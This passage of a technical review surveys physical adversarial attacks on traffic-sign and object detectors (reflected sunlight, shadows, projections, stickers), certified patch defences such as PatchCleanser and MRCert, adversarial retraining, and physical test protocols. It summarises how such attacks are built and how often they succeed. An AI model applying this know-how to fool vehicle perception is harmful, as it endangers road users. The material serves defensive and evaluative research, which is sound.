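A circle is a special case of an ellipse, so the best ellipse is never worse than the best circle. The ellipse's lower rate on US signs must come from the search, which adjusts five numbers instead of three and so takes fewer steps for the same number of queries. The team also suggests that perfect circles of light are rare in the training data.

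### Four signs on a campus

The team tested the attack on four working traffic signs on its university campus, using a round mirror to reflect sunlight onto each sign by day and a flashlight at night. The classifier misclassified all four signs under both kinds of light. It classified a "general caution" sign as "right-of-way at the next intersection" with 62% confidence by day and 99% at night.

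Four out of four is a small sample, and each result is a photograph of a spot the team had chosen and aimed. The team reports no success rate over many frames, distances or camera angles. It lists headlights among the light sources it simulates but did not include any in the physical test.

### Failures with no attacker

Hsiao and colleagues write that natural light attacks "may happen even without any attackers". They give the example of a car at night that misreads a dim stop sign because of reflections from its own headlights. To judge the claim, let $e(x, s)$ be 1 if the classifier misreads sign $x$ under light spot $s$, and 0 otherwise. An optimizer measures the worst-case rate, and a test with random spots measures the random-spot rate:

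$$\text{worst case} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\max_s e(x,s)\big], \qquad \text{random spot} = \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_s\big[e(x,s)\big]$$

The danger on the road also depends on how often such spots appear on signs. The number of failures is that frequency multiplied by the error rate for the spots that actually occur.

The worst-case rate can be high even when the random-spot rate is tiny. If each random spot had a 0.9% chance of fooling the classifier, at least one of 120 independent tries would succeed on about 66% of images, close to the 65.1% in the table for GTSRB-CNN by day. The real random-spot rate could be higher or lower than 0.9%, because some signs are easier to attack than others and the search is better than guessing.

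Researchers have measured the worst-case rate many times, though mostly on digital images. Hsiao and colleagues give no error rate for single random spots, although each of their searches starts from one. *RFLA* compared its search with random placement of white triangles, which succeeded on 81.5% of photographs. The random search ran under the same settings, so the 81.5% appears to reflect the best of many attempts on each image. Hu and Shi report that random triangles caused errors on 12.5% of images at their faintest setting and 79.9% at the setting they used for physical tests, compared with 22.6% and 87.9% after optimization. They do not say how many random triangles they tried per image. If they tried only one, most of the errors did not require a search, at least on photographs of everyday objects.

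Sato and colleagues made the clearest measurement on road signs, using randomly placed infrared spots. The spots seldom worked on stop signs but fooled some networks every time on speed limit signs. They looked purple or orange to the camera, so the results are weak evidence for how white light would perform.

Nobody appears to have measured how often a small, bright spot falls on a sign by chance. It is probably uncommon, because a reflected sunbeam widens with distance, at the same rate as the blur at a shadow's edge. Light from a window 80 metres away makes a patch at least 70 cm across, about the size of a sign, so a small spot needs a small reflector close to the sign. Large windows would usually light the whole sign or put one soft edge across it.

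Headlights also light the whole sign, and sign makers choose retroreflective materials so that drivers can read signs by headlight. According to *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, European rules limit headlights to about 22 lux at typical sign height from 9 metres away, which is plenty on a dark road but negligible by day. Tsuruoka and colleagues used headlights in an attack with a success rate of at least 93.4% at 35 metres in simulation, but they had to add patches of retroreflective material to the sign. These patches match the sign's colour by day and light up when the victim's headlights reach them.

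### Glare and low sun

Sun glare in the camera is a better-documented hazard. In *GLARE*, Gray, Moraes and colleagues (2022) collected 2,157 images from dashcam videos of US signs in strong glare. They point out that the LISA and GTSRB datasets contain no sun glare, so the standard sign classifiers are not trained on it. Seven types of detector trained on LISA had an average mAP of 19.4 on the glare images, compared with 39.6 when trained on glare images and 42.3 when trained on both.

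Factors other than glare may explain some of that gap. The detectors trained on glare images were also trained on pictures from the same cameras and city, and Gray and colleagues did not test the LISA-trained detectors on clear pictures from those cameras. Scores also varied widely between detectors, from 10.0 to 31.2 for those trained on LISA.

Their collection gives a rough idea of how often glare matters. From 40 hours and 25 minutes of video, they kept the 18 minutes and 11 seconds in which a sign and glare appeared together, or about 0.75%. The team filmed in Orlando, Florida, to collect examples, not to estimate a rate. The figure covers glare anywhere in the picture, not spots of light on signs.

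Other studies vary the light across the whole scene, without an attacker. *Impact of Light and Shadow on Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) changed the brightness of ImageNet photographs and noted that very few researchers had examined this. Khan, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Traffic Sign Recognition Under Visual Perturbations*, tested local patches of light on sign classifiers, but as a digital attack. Networks with a spatial transformer, a component that shifts and straightens the image before classification, resisted best.

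In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) simulated a car approaching a stop sign at 30 mph. They tested whether five detectors would identify the sign with confidence before the car came within its stopping distance of about 26 metres. The first set of tests covered 972 combinations of cloud, rain, fog, sun position and objects blocking the sign. In these tests, fog and a low sun impaired detection most. The lowest sun position was 10 degrees below the horizon, so much of the low-sun effect came from darkness rather than glare. The team also tested graffiti and adversarial patches on the sign, but not spots of light.

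## Defences against patches and light, 2018 to 2026

Most defences against printed patches depend on the patch being small. Some search the image for the patch, and others hide one part of the image at a time so that at least one view contains no patch. Shadows, projections and reflected sunlight can cover a whole sign, and the most effective defence against them so far has been retraining the classifier on altered images.

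Published results for a defence are hard to interpret unless the attack was adaptive, meaning the attacker knew how the defence worked and computed the attack to get past it. Otherwise the test may show only that an old attack fails against a changed system.

### Searching for the patch

A patch designed to work on any photograph will usually still work after a defender cuts it out and pastes it onto another photograph. *SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) uses this to detect patches. It finds the part of an image that most influenced the classifier, pastes it onto 100 ordinary photographs and counts how many of them then get the same label as the original image.

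To find that part, the program uses Grad-CAM, which uses the classifier's gradients to make a heatmap of the areas that raised a label's score. The heatmap may include the real object, so the program also computes heatmaps for other plausible labels and subtracts them. A large cut-out could cause errors just by covering the photograph underneath, so the program also fills the same outline with random noise and measures the classifier's confidence. It flags an image if these two measurements fall outside the range for clean images, so it needs no examples of attacks.

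The team tested SentiNet on Brown and colleagues' toaster patch, which covered about a quarter of each image. The patch fooled the classifier on 338 of 400 photographs, and SentiNet flagged 333 of these. It also wrongly flagged about 5% of clean photographs. In video of a printed patch beside a banana, it flagged 93.7% of 541 frames, and it wrongly flagged 9.8% of 610 clean frames. The team estimated that even efficient code would take about 2.5 seconds to check each image, and a car at 30 mph travels more than 30 metres in that time.

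Chou and colleagues then attacked their own defence, SentiNet, in seven ways. An attacker who changed the whole image could reproduce a chosen heatmap, but changes confined to a patch affected the heatmap only near the patch. An attacker could also make the patch fade from the heatmap, but the patch then fooled the classifier less often. They concluded that a patch that evades SentiNet no longer works on random photographs. This conclusion covers only patches meant for any scene. Stickers computed for one sign, like those of Eykholt and colleagues, do not need to work on other photographs.

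Other early defences erased the areas that the classifier seemed to rely on most, or smoothed areas with abrupt changes. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by Chiang and colleagues (2020) that showed such defences were still vulnerable. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can include it in the optimization, just as expectation over transformation includes changes of angle.

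Lovisotto and colleagues evaded SentiNet without adapting their attack to it. Their projected patterns cover the whole stop sign, so there is no small region to cut out, and SentiNet's two measurements were similar for attacked and clean frames. Across five light levels and two classifiers, SentiNet failed to flag 93% to 100% of the attacked frames, averaging about 96%. The team tested its own version of SentiNet, which used a different kind of heatmap because the original heatmaps were too coarse.

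### The first certified defences

A certified defence provides a proof for a particular image that no attack within a stated set can change the label. For patches, the set usually covers a single square of a given size, placed anywhere in the image and with any content. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that get both the correct label and a proof. It is a lower bound on accuracy under every attack in the set, including adaptive ones.

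The guarantee also applies to real stickers, provided that all the affected pixels stay inside the square. It holds for any content there, including colours changed by the printer, the light or the lens.

Chiang and colleagues gave the first such proof in 2020, using interval bound propagation. This method computes, layer by layer, the lowest and highest value each unit in the network could take for any pixel values under the patch. The patch cannot change the label if the lowest possible score for the correct class is above the highest possible score for every other class. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) notes that training requires so much computation that the method works only for small networks and low-resolution images.

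De-randomized smoothing, which Levine and Feizi published the same year, relies on a vote. The classifier sees the image many times, each time through a narrow strip with the rest hidden, and each view casts a vote for a label. A patch $p$ pixels wide can touch only $p + b - 1$ strips of width $b$. Each strip it touches could switch its vote from the correct label $y$ to a rival $c$, which reduces the lead by two. The patch therefore cannot change the result if the vote counts satisfy

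$$N_y - N_c > 2(p + b - 1)$$

For example, an image 224 pixels wide has 224 strips of 25 pixels if the strips wrap around its edge. A patch 32 pixels wide can touch 56 of them, so the correct label needs a lead of more than 112 votes. Few photographs are easy enough to recognise from narrow strips to produce that lead.

PatchGuard, an earlier defence from Xiang's group, uses a network in which each internal feature depends on only a small window of the image, so a patch can corrupt only a limited number of features. The defence then discards features that give suspiciously strong evidence for a label. The small windows also lower accuracy on clean images. According to Xiang and colleagues, earlier certified defences labelled at most about 55% of clean ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 80% to 90% for the best undefended classifiers.

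### Two rounds of masking

PatchCleanser leaves the classifier as it is and hides parts of the image instead. The defender doesn't know where the patch is, so the program uses a set of square masks that together cover every position it could have. If an image is $n$ pixels wide, the patch is at most $p$ pixels wide and the defender can afford $k$ mask positions along each side, the spacing $s$ between masks and the width $m$ of each mask are

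$$s = \left\lceil \frac{n - p + 1}{k} \right\rceil, \qquad m = p + s - 1$$

A patch that starts before pixel $s$ fits entirely under the first mask, one that starts anywhere from pixel $s$ to $2s-1$ fits under the second, and so on. For a 32-pixel patch on a 224-pixel image with six positions per side, the program needs 36 masks, each 64 pixels wide and hiding about 8% of the image.

In the first round, the program applies each mask separately and records the classifier's label. If all the labels agree, it returns that label. If they disagree, it keeps each mask that gave a minority label in place and adds every mask in turn as a second one. If a mask's minority label stays the same under every second mask, the program returns that label. Otherwise, it returns the majority label from the first round.

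Suppose the classifier labels the clean image correctly under every pair of masks, including pairs that use the same mask twice. Then no single patch of the assumed size can make the program return a wrong label. At least one mask, call it $m^*$, covers the patch completely. With $m^*$ in place, the patched image is identical to the clean image under the same mask. The program has three ways to return a label, and each gives the correct one:

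1. If all the first-round labels agree, they must be correct, because the view under $m^*$ gets the correct label.
2. If a mask gives a wrong minority label, the second round also tries $m^*$ on top of it. That view contains no patch, so it gets the correct label. The two-mask views therefore don't all give the wrong label, and the program rejects it.
3. If the majority label is wrong, the label under $m^*$ is a correct minority label. Every second mask added to $m^*$ also gives the correct label, so the program returns it and never falls back on the majority.

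The proof requires the classifier to be right under every pair of masks. With 36 masks, there are 666 views to check, including those with a single mask. One wrong answer prevents certification, although the image may still be safe.

### How certified accuracy changes with patch size

The masks have to grow with the patch, so larger patches leave the classifier less to work with. Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *CertMask*, give these figures for ImageNet, where a 2% patch is about 32 pixels wide:

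| Defence | Clean accuracy with a 2% patch assumed | Certified, 1% patch | Certified, 2% patch | Certified, 3% patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De-randomized smoothing | 44.4% | 17.7% | 14.0% | 11.2% |
| PatchGuard | 54.6% | 32.3% | 26.0% | 19.7% |
| PatchCleanser with a vision transformer | 83.9% | 66.4% | 62.1% | 59.0% |

The same transformer without a defence labelled 84.8% of clean photographs correctly, so PatchCleanser lowered clean accuracy by less than one percentage point. Certification is easier on datasets with fewer classes. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, PatchCleanser reached a certified accuracy of 96.4% against a patch covering 2% of the image.

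CertMask's reported figures are higher, at 77.6%, 75.5% and 74.0% for the three patch sizes on ImageNet. It uses one round of masks, placed so that six of them cover any possible patch. If the views disagree and one label appears exactly six times, the program returns that label. Otherwise it returns the most common one. The paper proves that the masks cover the patch, but not that this rule returns the correct label.

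The rule could give the wrong label even when every view without the patch is classified correctly. By the paper's formula, the setting for a 2% patch needs 1,176 masks, more than the 666 views PatchCleanser needs in the example above. Suppose the six views without the patch get the correct label, as does a seventh in which a mask hides most of the patch, and the other 1,169 all get the same wrong label. No label then appears exactly six times, so the program returns the wrong one. CertMask's 75.5% is therefore not the same kind of guarantee as PatchCleanser's 62.1%.

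PatchCleanser's proof also starts from a clean image with a known label, which a camera on the road cannot supply. A defender could check whether every masked view of an incoming image gets the same label as the unmasked image. But Zhou and colleagues prove that this check can never certify an image whose label a patch has already changed, because the mask that hides the patch restores the original label.

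Their own defence, MRCert, uses views with up to four masks and can certify some of these images. They tested it on ImageNet photographs with computed patches 16 pixels wide, about 0.5% of the image. Of the photographs that fooled the unprotected classifier, MRCert correctly labelled and certified 35.1%. PatchCURE, a faster successor to PatchCleanser, certified none. On clean photographs, MRCert certified fewer than PatchCURE, 57.8% compared with 63.5%. For 32-pixel patches, the figures were 39.5% and 53.4%.

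### Certifying traffic signs

Traffic signs proved hard to certify, even though there are few classes and networks label them almost perfectly. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that with ordinary training, PatchCleanser certified only 1.7% of German signs on a small network and 4.8% on ResNet-50, for a patch covering 2.4% of the image.

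A sign's meaning often depends on a small symbol in the middle, and one mask can hide it. On the small network, masks at the edge caused errors on about 3% of images, and the four central masks on 50% to 59%. None of the 651 speed limit signs in the test received a certificate, since signs for 30, 50 and 80 look the same without their digits. Another defence, which certifies patch detection, had the same difficulty. In *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025), its certified accuracy was lower on German signs than on ImageNet, although its ordinary accuracy was generally higher.

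Saxena and colleagues retrained the networks on images partly covered by random pairs of PatchCleanser's masks, choosing central masks more often. This raised certified accuracy to 53.5% on the small network and 60.0% on ResNet-50, presumably because the classifier learned to use whatever remained visible around the mask. Clean accuracy with the defence fell by 0.6 percentage points on the small network and 2.4 on ResNet-50. They also tested patched images, using only digital patches computed against the undefended networks. PatchCleanser with an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 labelled 74.6% of these images correctly, slightly fewer than the undefended network's 76.6%. After the new training, it labelled 85.7% correctly.

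Real stickers can easily fall outside the guarantee. The patch in this test was 5 pixels wide in a 32-pixel image, equivalent to about 12 cm on a stop sign that fills the picture. Sticker attacks often use two separate bars instead of one square, and the bars in a 2026 test described below covered about 19% of the sign. PatchCleanser can handle two patches in principle, but Zhou and colleagues found that PatchCURE could not certify any image against two patches that each covered about 4.6% of it.

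### Why the proofs do not cover light

All these proofs assume that the attacker changes one small region and leaves every other pixel unchanged. A projected pattern can change a whole sign, and a shadow can cover much of it. Light can also darken the rest of the picture by triggering the camera's automatic exposure.

Assuming a larger patch does not solve the problem. Suppose the attacker may change a square covering about half of a 32 by 32 pixel image. With six mask positions along each side, PatchCleanser needs masks 24 pixels wide, and two of them in opposite corners hide 87.5% of the image. The classifier would have to identify the sign from the two small corners still visible. In Lyu and colleagues' tests on ImageNet, PatchCleanser's certified accuracy was close to zero when the patch covered about a third of the image.

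A patch guarantee could cover a small spot of reflected sunlight, provided that the exposure stayed the same. A proof for large shadows would need to cover a different set of changes, such as every triangular shadow up to a certain darkness. That set would exclude most of the arbitrary changes a patch proof has to allow, but none of these defences uses it.

### Retraining on altered images

Adversarial training adds altered images with their correct labels to the training set. Lovisotto and colleagues retrained the two small sign classifiers this way, using images from the fast gradient sign method instead of projections. They then ran the new networks on their recorded videos of stop signs under projected light. The table shows the share of frames in which each network missed the sign. For the original networks it uses the higher of the two sets of rates in the paper:

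| Ambient light | GTSRB-CNN, original | GTSRB-CNN, retrained | LISA-CNN, original | LISA-CNN, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 lux | 99.96% | 20.23% | 100.00% | 0.06% |
| 180 lux | 90.53% | 23.57% | 99.95% | 0.88% |
| 300 lux | 56.51% | 48.18% | 99.81% | 0.00% |
| 440 lux | 56.34% | 40.24% | 98.44% | 0.59% |
| 600 lux | 12.79% | 10.91% | 69.05% | 0.04% |

Clean accuracy fell by only 0.39 percentage points on GTSRB-CNN and 0.35 on LISA-CNN. But the projections in the videos were computed for the original networks. An attacker could compute new ones for the retrained networks, and Lovisotto and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test this. The near-zero rates for LISA-CNN therefore show that the old projections transfer badly to the retrained network, which may still be vulnerable to projections computed for it.

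The team also tried resizing and padding each image at random before classification. The attack already allowed for changes of size, so this gave little protection. In brighter light it made the results much worse, raising GTSRB-CNN's miss rate at 600 lux from 13% to 51%. The team concluded that the original networks had been trained on images with too little variation.

Zhong and colleagues retrained their networks on images with random shadows of varying darkness, because finding the worst shadow for every training image would have taken too long. As a stricter test of this defence, they ran the attack against the retrained networks. The attack's failure rate rose from 1.73% to 40.93% on LISA-CNN and from 9.53% to 25.57% on GTSRB-CNN, while clean accuracy fell by less than 0.1 percentage points on both. The average number of queries in a successful attack rose from 91 to 850 on LISA-CNN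 and from 127 to 465 on GTSRB-CNN.

The shadow attack still succeeded on 59% of images for LISA-CNN and 74% for GTSRB-CNN. These results are much worse than those for projections, but the tests differed too much to show which kind of light is harder to defend against. Zhong and colleagues let the attacker search for new shadows after the retraining, while Lovisotto and colleagues reused old projections.

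Hsiao and colleagues compared retraining with three filters that process the image before classification. The attack used simulated spots of light on daytime images, with up to 120 queries per image. These are its success rates:

| Network | No defence | JPEG compression | Random resizing and padding | Image-cleaning network | Retraining on light spots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB-CNN | 65% | 61% | 67% | 68% | 18% |
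| Second German network | 61% | 66% | 63% | 64% | 17% |
| LISA-CNN | 82% | 76% | 76% | 78% | 21% |
| Second US network | 73% | 68% | 77% | 77% | 12% |

Retraining reduced the attack success rate by 44 to 61 percentage points, while the filters' effects ranged from a 6-point reduction to a 5-point increase. JPEG compression mainly discards fine detail, so a spot of light, which is large and smooth, survives it.

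The limit of 120 queries may make retraining look more effective than it is. Hsiao and colleagues chose it because extra queries barely improved the attack on the original networks, but Zhong and colleagues' results suggest that attacks on a retrained network can need far more queries. The retraining also used the attack's own simulated spots. The comparison does not include the retrained networks' accuracy on clean images or a test with real sunlight.

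### Training with written descriptions

Retraining on one kind of altered image requires the defender to anticipate the attack. In August 2026, MohajerAnsari and colleagues proposed LAMDA, a method that uses no adversarial examples. It builds on their observation that vision-language models, which process both pictures and text, are relatively robust to altered signs. These models are too slow for use in a car, so LAMDA uses language only while training a smaller network.

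A vision-language model first describes each type of sign in a sentence, such as "white sign, red border, number 50". A second model turns the descriptions and the sign names into lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The small network then trains on clean images with three losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{CE} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{align} + \mu\,\mathcal{L}_{proto}$$

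The first is the ordinary classification loss. The second, $\mathcal{L}_{align}$, pulls the network's internal representation of an image towards the description of its sign. The third, $\mathcal{L}_{proto}$, adjusts the scores so that signs with similar names get similar scores. After training, the team discards the text and keeps an ordinary classifier that runs as fast as before.

The team tested four networks on shadows, light spots and stickers made with Eykholt and colleagues' RP2 method. The table shows how many percentage points LAMDA added to each network's accuracy:

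| Network | German signs: shadow | German signs: light | German signs: RP2 | US signs: shadow | US signs: light | US signs: RP2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 12.5 | 3.6 | 4.4 | 4.7 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| ResNet-34 | 9.3 | 2.3 | 5.1 | 6.5 | 13.2 | 7.9 |
| Swin-T | 3.3 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 4.5 | 11.3 | 2.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | 8.2 | 4.3 | 1.9 | 10.2 | 1.5 | 2.8 |

All 24 changes are improvements, but ResNet-18 still mislabelled 26% of the shadowed German signs, and ResNet-34 mislabelled about 45% of the US signs with light spots. Nine other defences, including filters and changes to training, each reduced accuracy in at least one setting. Some beat LAMDA on a particular attack, as JPEG compression did on stickers with ResNet-18. The team allowed only clean training images, so it left adversarial training out of the comparison.

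The content of the descriptions seems to matter. When the team replaced them with irrelevant text, ResNet-18's accuracy on shadowed German signs fell by 6.4 percentage points instead of rising by 12.5. The results on clean German signs need an independent check, because the reported gains imply that all four networks reached 99.99% accuracy, or about one error in 10,000 images, although two started at 96%.

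As with the shadowed images described earlier, the team computed all the attack images against GTSRB-CNN and LISA-CNN, so the results measure resistance to transferred attacks. An attacker with access to a LAMDA-trained network could compute gradients through it, but the team left testing this attack to future work.

The team also put two printed bars on a real "speed limit 35" sign and photographed it from four distances between 0.76 and 4.6 metres. The ordinary networks labelled the sign correctly in 6 of 16 cases, and the LAMDA networks in 12 of 16. The 16 cases are not independent trials, because they come from four networks classifying the sign at the same four distances. These stickers were not computed against the tested networks either.

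## How physical attacks are tested, 2020 to 2026

MohajerAnsari and colleagues tested their stickers on one real sign at four distances. Many physical tests are about that small, because every extra distance, angle or light level requires more mounting and filming. Digital tests can cover thousands of images, but they have to simulate the printer, the light and the camera. Since about 2020, researchers have built tests that try to be both large and realistic, and the measured success rate depends heavily on which test is used.

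| Method | What the tester does | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Digital pasting | Turns, resizes and brightens the patch in software and pastes it over a photograph | The surface under the patch, the light in the scene, the printer and the camera |
| Rendering | Fits the patch to the angle and lighting of a real object in a photograph | Printing errors, gloss and the camera's response to the patch |
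| Photographing a print | Prints the patch, puts it in place and takes pictures | Every distance, angle and light level that nobody photographed |
| Scene reconstruction | Builds a 3D model of a real place, attaches the patch and renders new views | Printing errors, changes of light and weather, and mistakes in the model |

Driving simulators offer full control of the camera and the weather, but their streets are artificial.

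### Photographs by volunteers

Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019), in *APRICOT*, published the first public collection of photographed patches. They printed 60 patches, each about 25 cm across, designed to make a detector report something that was not there, such as an apple or a suitcase. Twenty volunteers took 1,011 phone pictures of them in public places, choosing their own distances, angles and lighting. The table shows how often each detector reported the target object, or any object, at a patch computed for that detector:

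| Detector | Target object, digital | Target object, photographed | Any object, digital | Any object, photographed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 50% | 17% | 89% | 43% |
| SSD | 23% | 6% | 70% | 20% |
| RetinaNet | 39% | 3% | 78% | 29% |

Printing and photography did not cause the whole drop, because the photographed patches were also smaller. They typically covered about 2% of the image, compared with 5% to 25% for the digital ones. The team had not simulated any size that small when using expectation over transformation to compute the patches, so most of the photographs fell outside the range the patches were optimized for. Some of the "any object" errors probably came from the outline of the card, since detectors often labelled square patches "kite" and round ones "doughnut".

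*Segment and Complete* (2021) added exact outlines of the patches to the collection, for testing defences that find and remove patches. The collection is less useful for testing new attacks, because the patches in the photographs cannot be changed.

### Rendering patches onto real road signs

*REAP* (Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2023) introduced a test that can be used with any patch. The team annotated 14,651 road signs in street photographs from around the world. For most signs, software traced the outline, found four reference points such as corners, and calculated how a flat patch would look from the camera's angle. The team checked the results by hand.

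The software then adjusts the patch $P$ to the light in the photograph:

$$P_{relit} = \alpha P + \beta$$

The method sets $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from the sign's own pixel values, so that a fifth of them lie below $\beta$ and a fifth lie above $\alpha + \beta$. Suppose that, on a sign in dim light, $\beta$ is 0.1 and $\alpha + \beta$ is 0.5. Then $\alpha$ is 0.4, the patch's black becomes 0.1, its white becomes 0.5, and it keeps only 40% of its contrast. The same $\alpha$ and $\beta$ apply to red, green and blue and to the whole sign, so the method cannot reproduce coloured light or a shadow across half the sign.

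To check the rendering, the team photographed signs with and without a printed patch, 44 pairs in all. The root-mean-square difference between the rendered and photographed pixel values was 0.11, or about 28 levels out of 255 if the scale runs from 0 to 1. The test did not compare a detector's errors on the rendered and photographed images.

Hingun and colleagues compared their test with a simpler one of the kind common in earlier papers, which places a clean drawing of each sign on random backgrounds. They computed one patch for each of 11 sign shapes and sizes, using full knowledge of the detector. An attack succeeded if the detector missed or mislabelled a sign it had detected without the patch.

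| Patch | Signs | Faster R-CNN | YOLOF | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 inches | Drawings | 73.1% | 88.6% | 56.9% |
| 10 × 10 inches | Photographs | 39.2% | 38.9% | 28.0% |
| 10 × 20 inches | Drawings | 88.3% | 91.1% | 72.6% |
| 10 × 20 inches | Photographs | 56.1% | 52.8% | 38.4% |
| Two of 10 × 20 inches | Drawings | 99.6% | 100.0% | 96.4% |
| Two of 10 × 20 inches | Photographs | 82.0% | 86.1% | 83.5% |

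The smallest patch's success rate was 29 to 50 percentage points lower on photographs than on drawings. Hingun and colleagues conclude that patches threaten road signs less than people had believed, a conclusion that fits small patches best. The largest patches, which would cover about 37% of a stop sign 36 inches (91 cm) across, still succeeded more than 80% of the time. The team describes them as close in size to those in earlier sign attacks. The paper's text understates the smallest patch's effect in this comparison, giving an increase in the miss rate of 8 to 12 points where its table implies 23 to 32.

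Lighting explains much of the gap. When the team switched off the relighting step, attack success rose by 14 points on Faster R-CNN and 23 on YOLOF, and changes to the geometry had less effect. The drawings also gave the attacker an unfair advantage, because the program computed each patch on the same drawing used to test it. The photographs showed signs that the program had not used to compute the patch.

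### Cardboard figures and a screen

In November 2025, Bagley and colleagues isolated the effect of distance on patches that hide people from a detector by keeping other conditions fixed. They stood life-sized cardboard cut-outs of six celebrities in a laboratory with constant lighting and showed the patches on a flat screen in front of the cut-outs, so they could change the patch without printing or moving anything. They filmed from 2 to 9 metres away, up to 45 degrees to either side and up to 20 degrees above or below. As controls, they filmed the same cut-outs with a black screen and with random noise.

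The patches generally lost their effect as the camera moved away, but the detector's score jumped sharply at some distances. The team suspects that lighting and losses in the camera caused these jumps. The score for figures without a patch also fell with distance, so a low score at 9 metres does not by itself show that a patch works. Turning the camera to the side usually weakened the patches too, though some kept part of their effect at extreme angles.

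A screen emits its own light, so this protocol can't test printed colours or the effect of a darker room on a paper patch. The team also tried the patches on real people, but most shifts or rotations stopped the patches from working. They tested transfer to other detectors in the laboratory too, but left out the figures because the results "were not good enough to be reported". The paper includes the digital transfer results, which were better, so a reader comparing papers would get too favourable an impression of transfer.

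### One patch from many viewpoints

In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) use software to test a patch from different camera positions. They photograph a real scene from many sides and use Gaussian splatting to turn the pictures into a 3D model made of soft, coloured blobs. They compute a patch for one view, fix it to the object in the model, and render the scene from other positions without changing the patch. They call the set of viewing conditions under which the patch succeeds its operational envelope.

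To validate the method, they printed patches for seven objects, including three road signs and a laptop, and took about 300 pictures of each. They then rendered the model from the same camera positions. For comparison, they also pasted the patch digitally onto renders of the clean scene, adjusting its shape to the viewpoint. The table shows how often a classifier gave the attacker's chosen label:

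| Distance | Angle | Photographs | Digital pasting | AdvScene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.6% | 50.0% | 58.6% |
| Under 1 m | 15° to 45° | 30.2% | 57.7% | 31.7% |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.2% | 59.9% | 0.0% |
| 1 to 3 m | Under 15° | 60.7% | 44.5% | 63.7% |
| 1 to 3 m | 15° to 45° | 49.0% | 47.2% | 53.4% |
| 1 to 3 m | Over 45° | 66.9% | 55.6% | 61.6% |
| Over 3 m | Under 15° | 24.7% | 13.9% | 42.2% |
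| Over 3 m | 15° to 45° | 20.2% | 8.3% | 34.8% |
| All | All | 45.3% | 51.7% | 46.0% |

Digital pasting failed for close views from the side, where it predicted 60% success for patches that almost never worked. AdvScene was accurate for these views. Its overall figure was within a percentage point of the photographs, but this overstates its accuracy because errors in different rows partly cancel. Beyond 3 metres, it overestimated success by 15 to 17 percentage points, and digital pasting was more accurate. Yuan and Zhang attribute this to the small number of pixels on a distant object and errors in the model. They therefore base their main conclusions on shorter distances, but a car's camera usually captures a road sign from further away.

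They then rendered 2,457 views of each of 87 other scenes. Patches worked best near the view for which they had been computed and less well as the camera moved away. Those computed without expectation over transformation hardly worked from any other view. Simulating changes in angle, position and size did the most to widen the range of views from which patches worked, while simulating blur or camera noise alone had almost no effect. The non-printability score also made little difference, but the test involved no printing, so it could not have shown the score's benefit.

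### When a digital score picks the wrong attack

Experiments on hiding cars from overhead cameras show that attacks can rank differently in digital and physical tests. This matters because a digital test that overstated every attack could still be useful if it ranked them correctly. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested two designs against YOLOv3. One was a printed sheet of 119 by 84 cm on the car's roof, and the other was three strips on the ground around the car, each 3.2 metres long. They filmed from the tenth floor of a building and from a drone at 60 metres. The need for aviation approval and the availability of staff limited how many conditions they could test.

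Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, computed new patches of both designs and compared their digital results with Du and colleagues' outdoor measurements. Digitally, the strips were stronger. They cut the detector's score for a car by 85.5% on average, compared with 72.6% for the roof sheet. Du and colleagues' own digital results had the same order. Outdoors, the roof sheet was stronger on both of the cars that allow a direct comparison. These figures are the average score with the patch divided by the average score without it, so lower is better for the attacker:

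| Car, parked in sunlight | Sheet on the roof | Strips around the car |
|---|---|---|
| Grey | 0.251 | 0.429 |
| White | 0.285 | 0.748 |

Woo and Lee suggest that small placement errors and changes of viewpoint disrupt the strips, which depend on their exact position relative to the car, while the sheet moves with the roof. Nobody has tested this explanation, and two cars are little evidence for a general rule. The location mattered as much as the design. With a roof sheet, the white car had a ratio of 0.285 in the street but 0.746 in a car park.

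Whether the digital test ranks the patches wrongly also depends on the score used. Woo and Lee also measured mean average precision (mAP), which the roof sheet lowered to 6.0% and the strips to 7.5%, so the roof sheet was already slightly stronger by that measure. They conclude that simulating rain, fog and snow while computing a patch does not help, because it reduced the patch's effect on the detector's score. But measured by mAP, it made the patch stronger in all six of their comparisons.

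A score ratio doesn't show whether the detector missed the car. If a car scores 0.9 without a patch, a ratio of 0.748 means it scores 0.67 with one, which still counts as a detection at the common threshold of 0.5.

### Computing the patch in the scene itself

Attackers can avoid a misleading simulation by optimizing a patch on the real object. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* describes PAPLA, which projects a patch onto the object, photographs it, updates the patch from the photograph and repeats. Nichols and Jasper searched for a single square of light in this way in 2018, whereas PAPLA adjusts a whole pattern, using existing patch attacks to compute each update.

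Printed patches computed digitally left YOLOv3's confidence at 1.00 for a small stop sign and 0.96 for a model car. Patches that PAPLA computed in the scene lowered it to 0 and 0.16. But PAPLA's patches were also projected instead of printed, and by one measure the projector altered the picture about four times as much as the printed patch did. Projecting the digitally computed patch would have separated the effect of using light from the effect of computing the patch in the scene.

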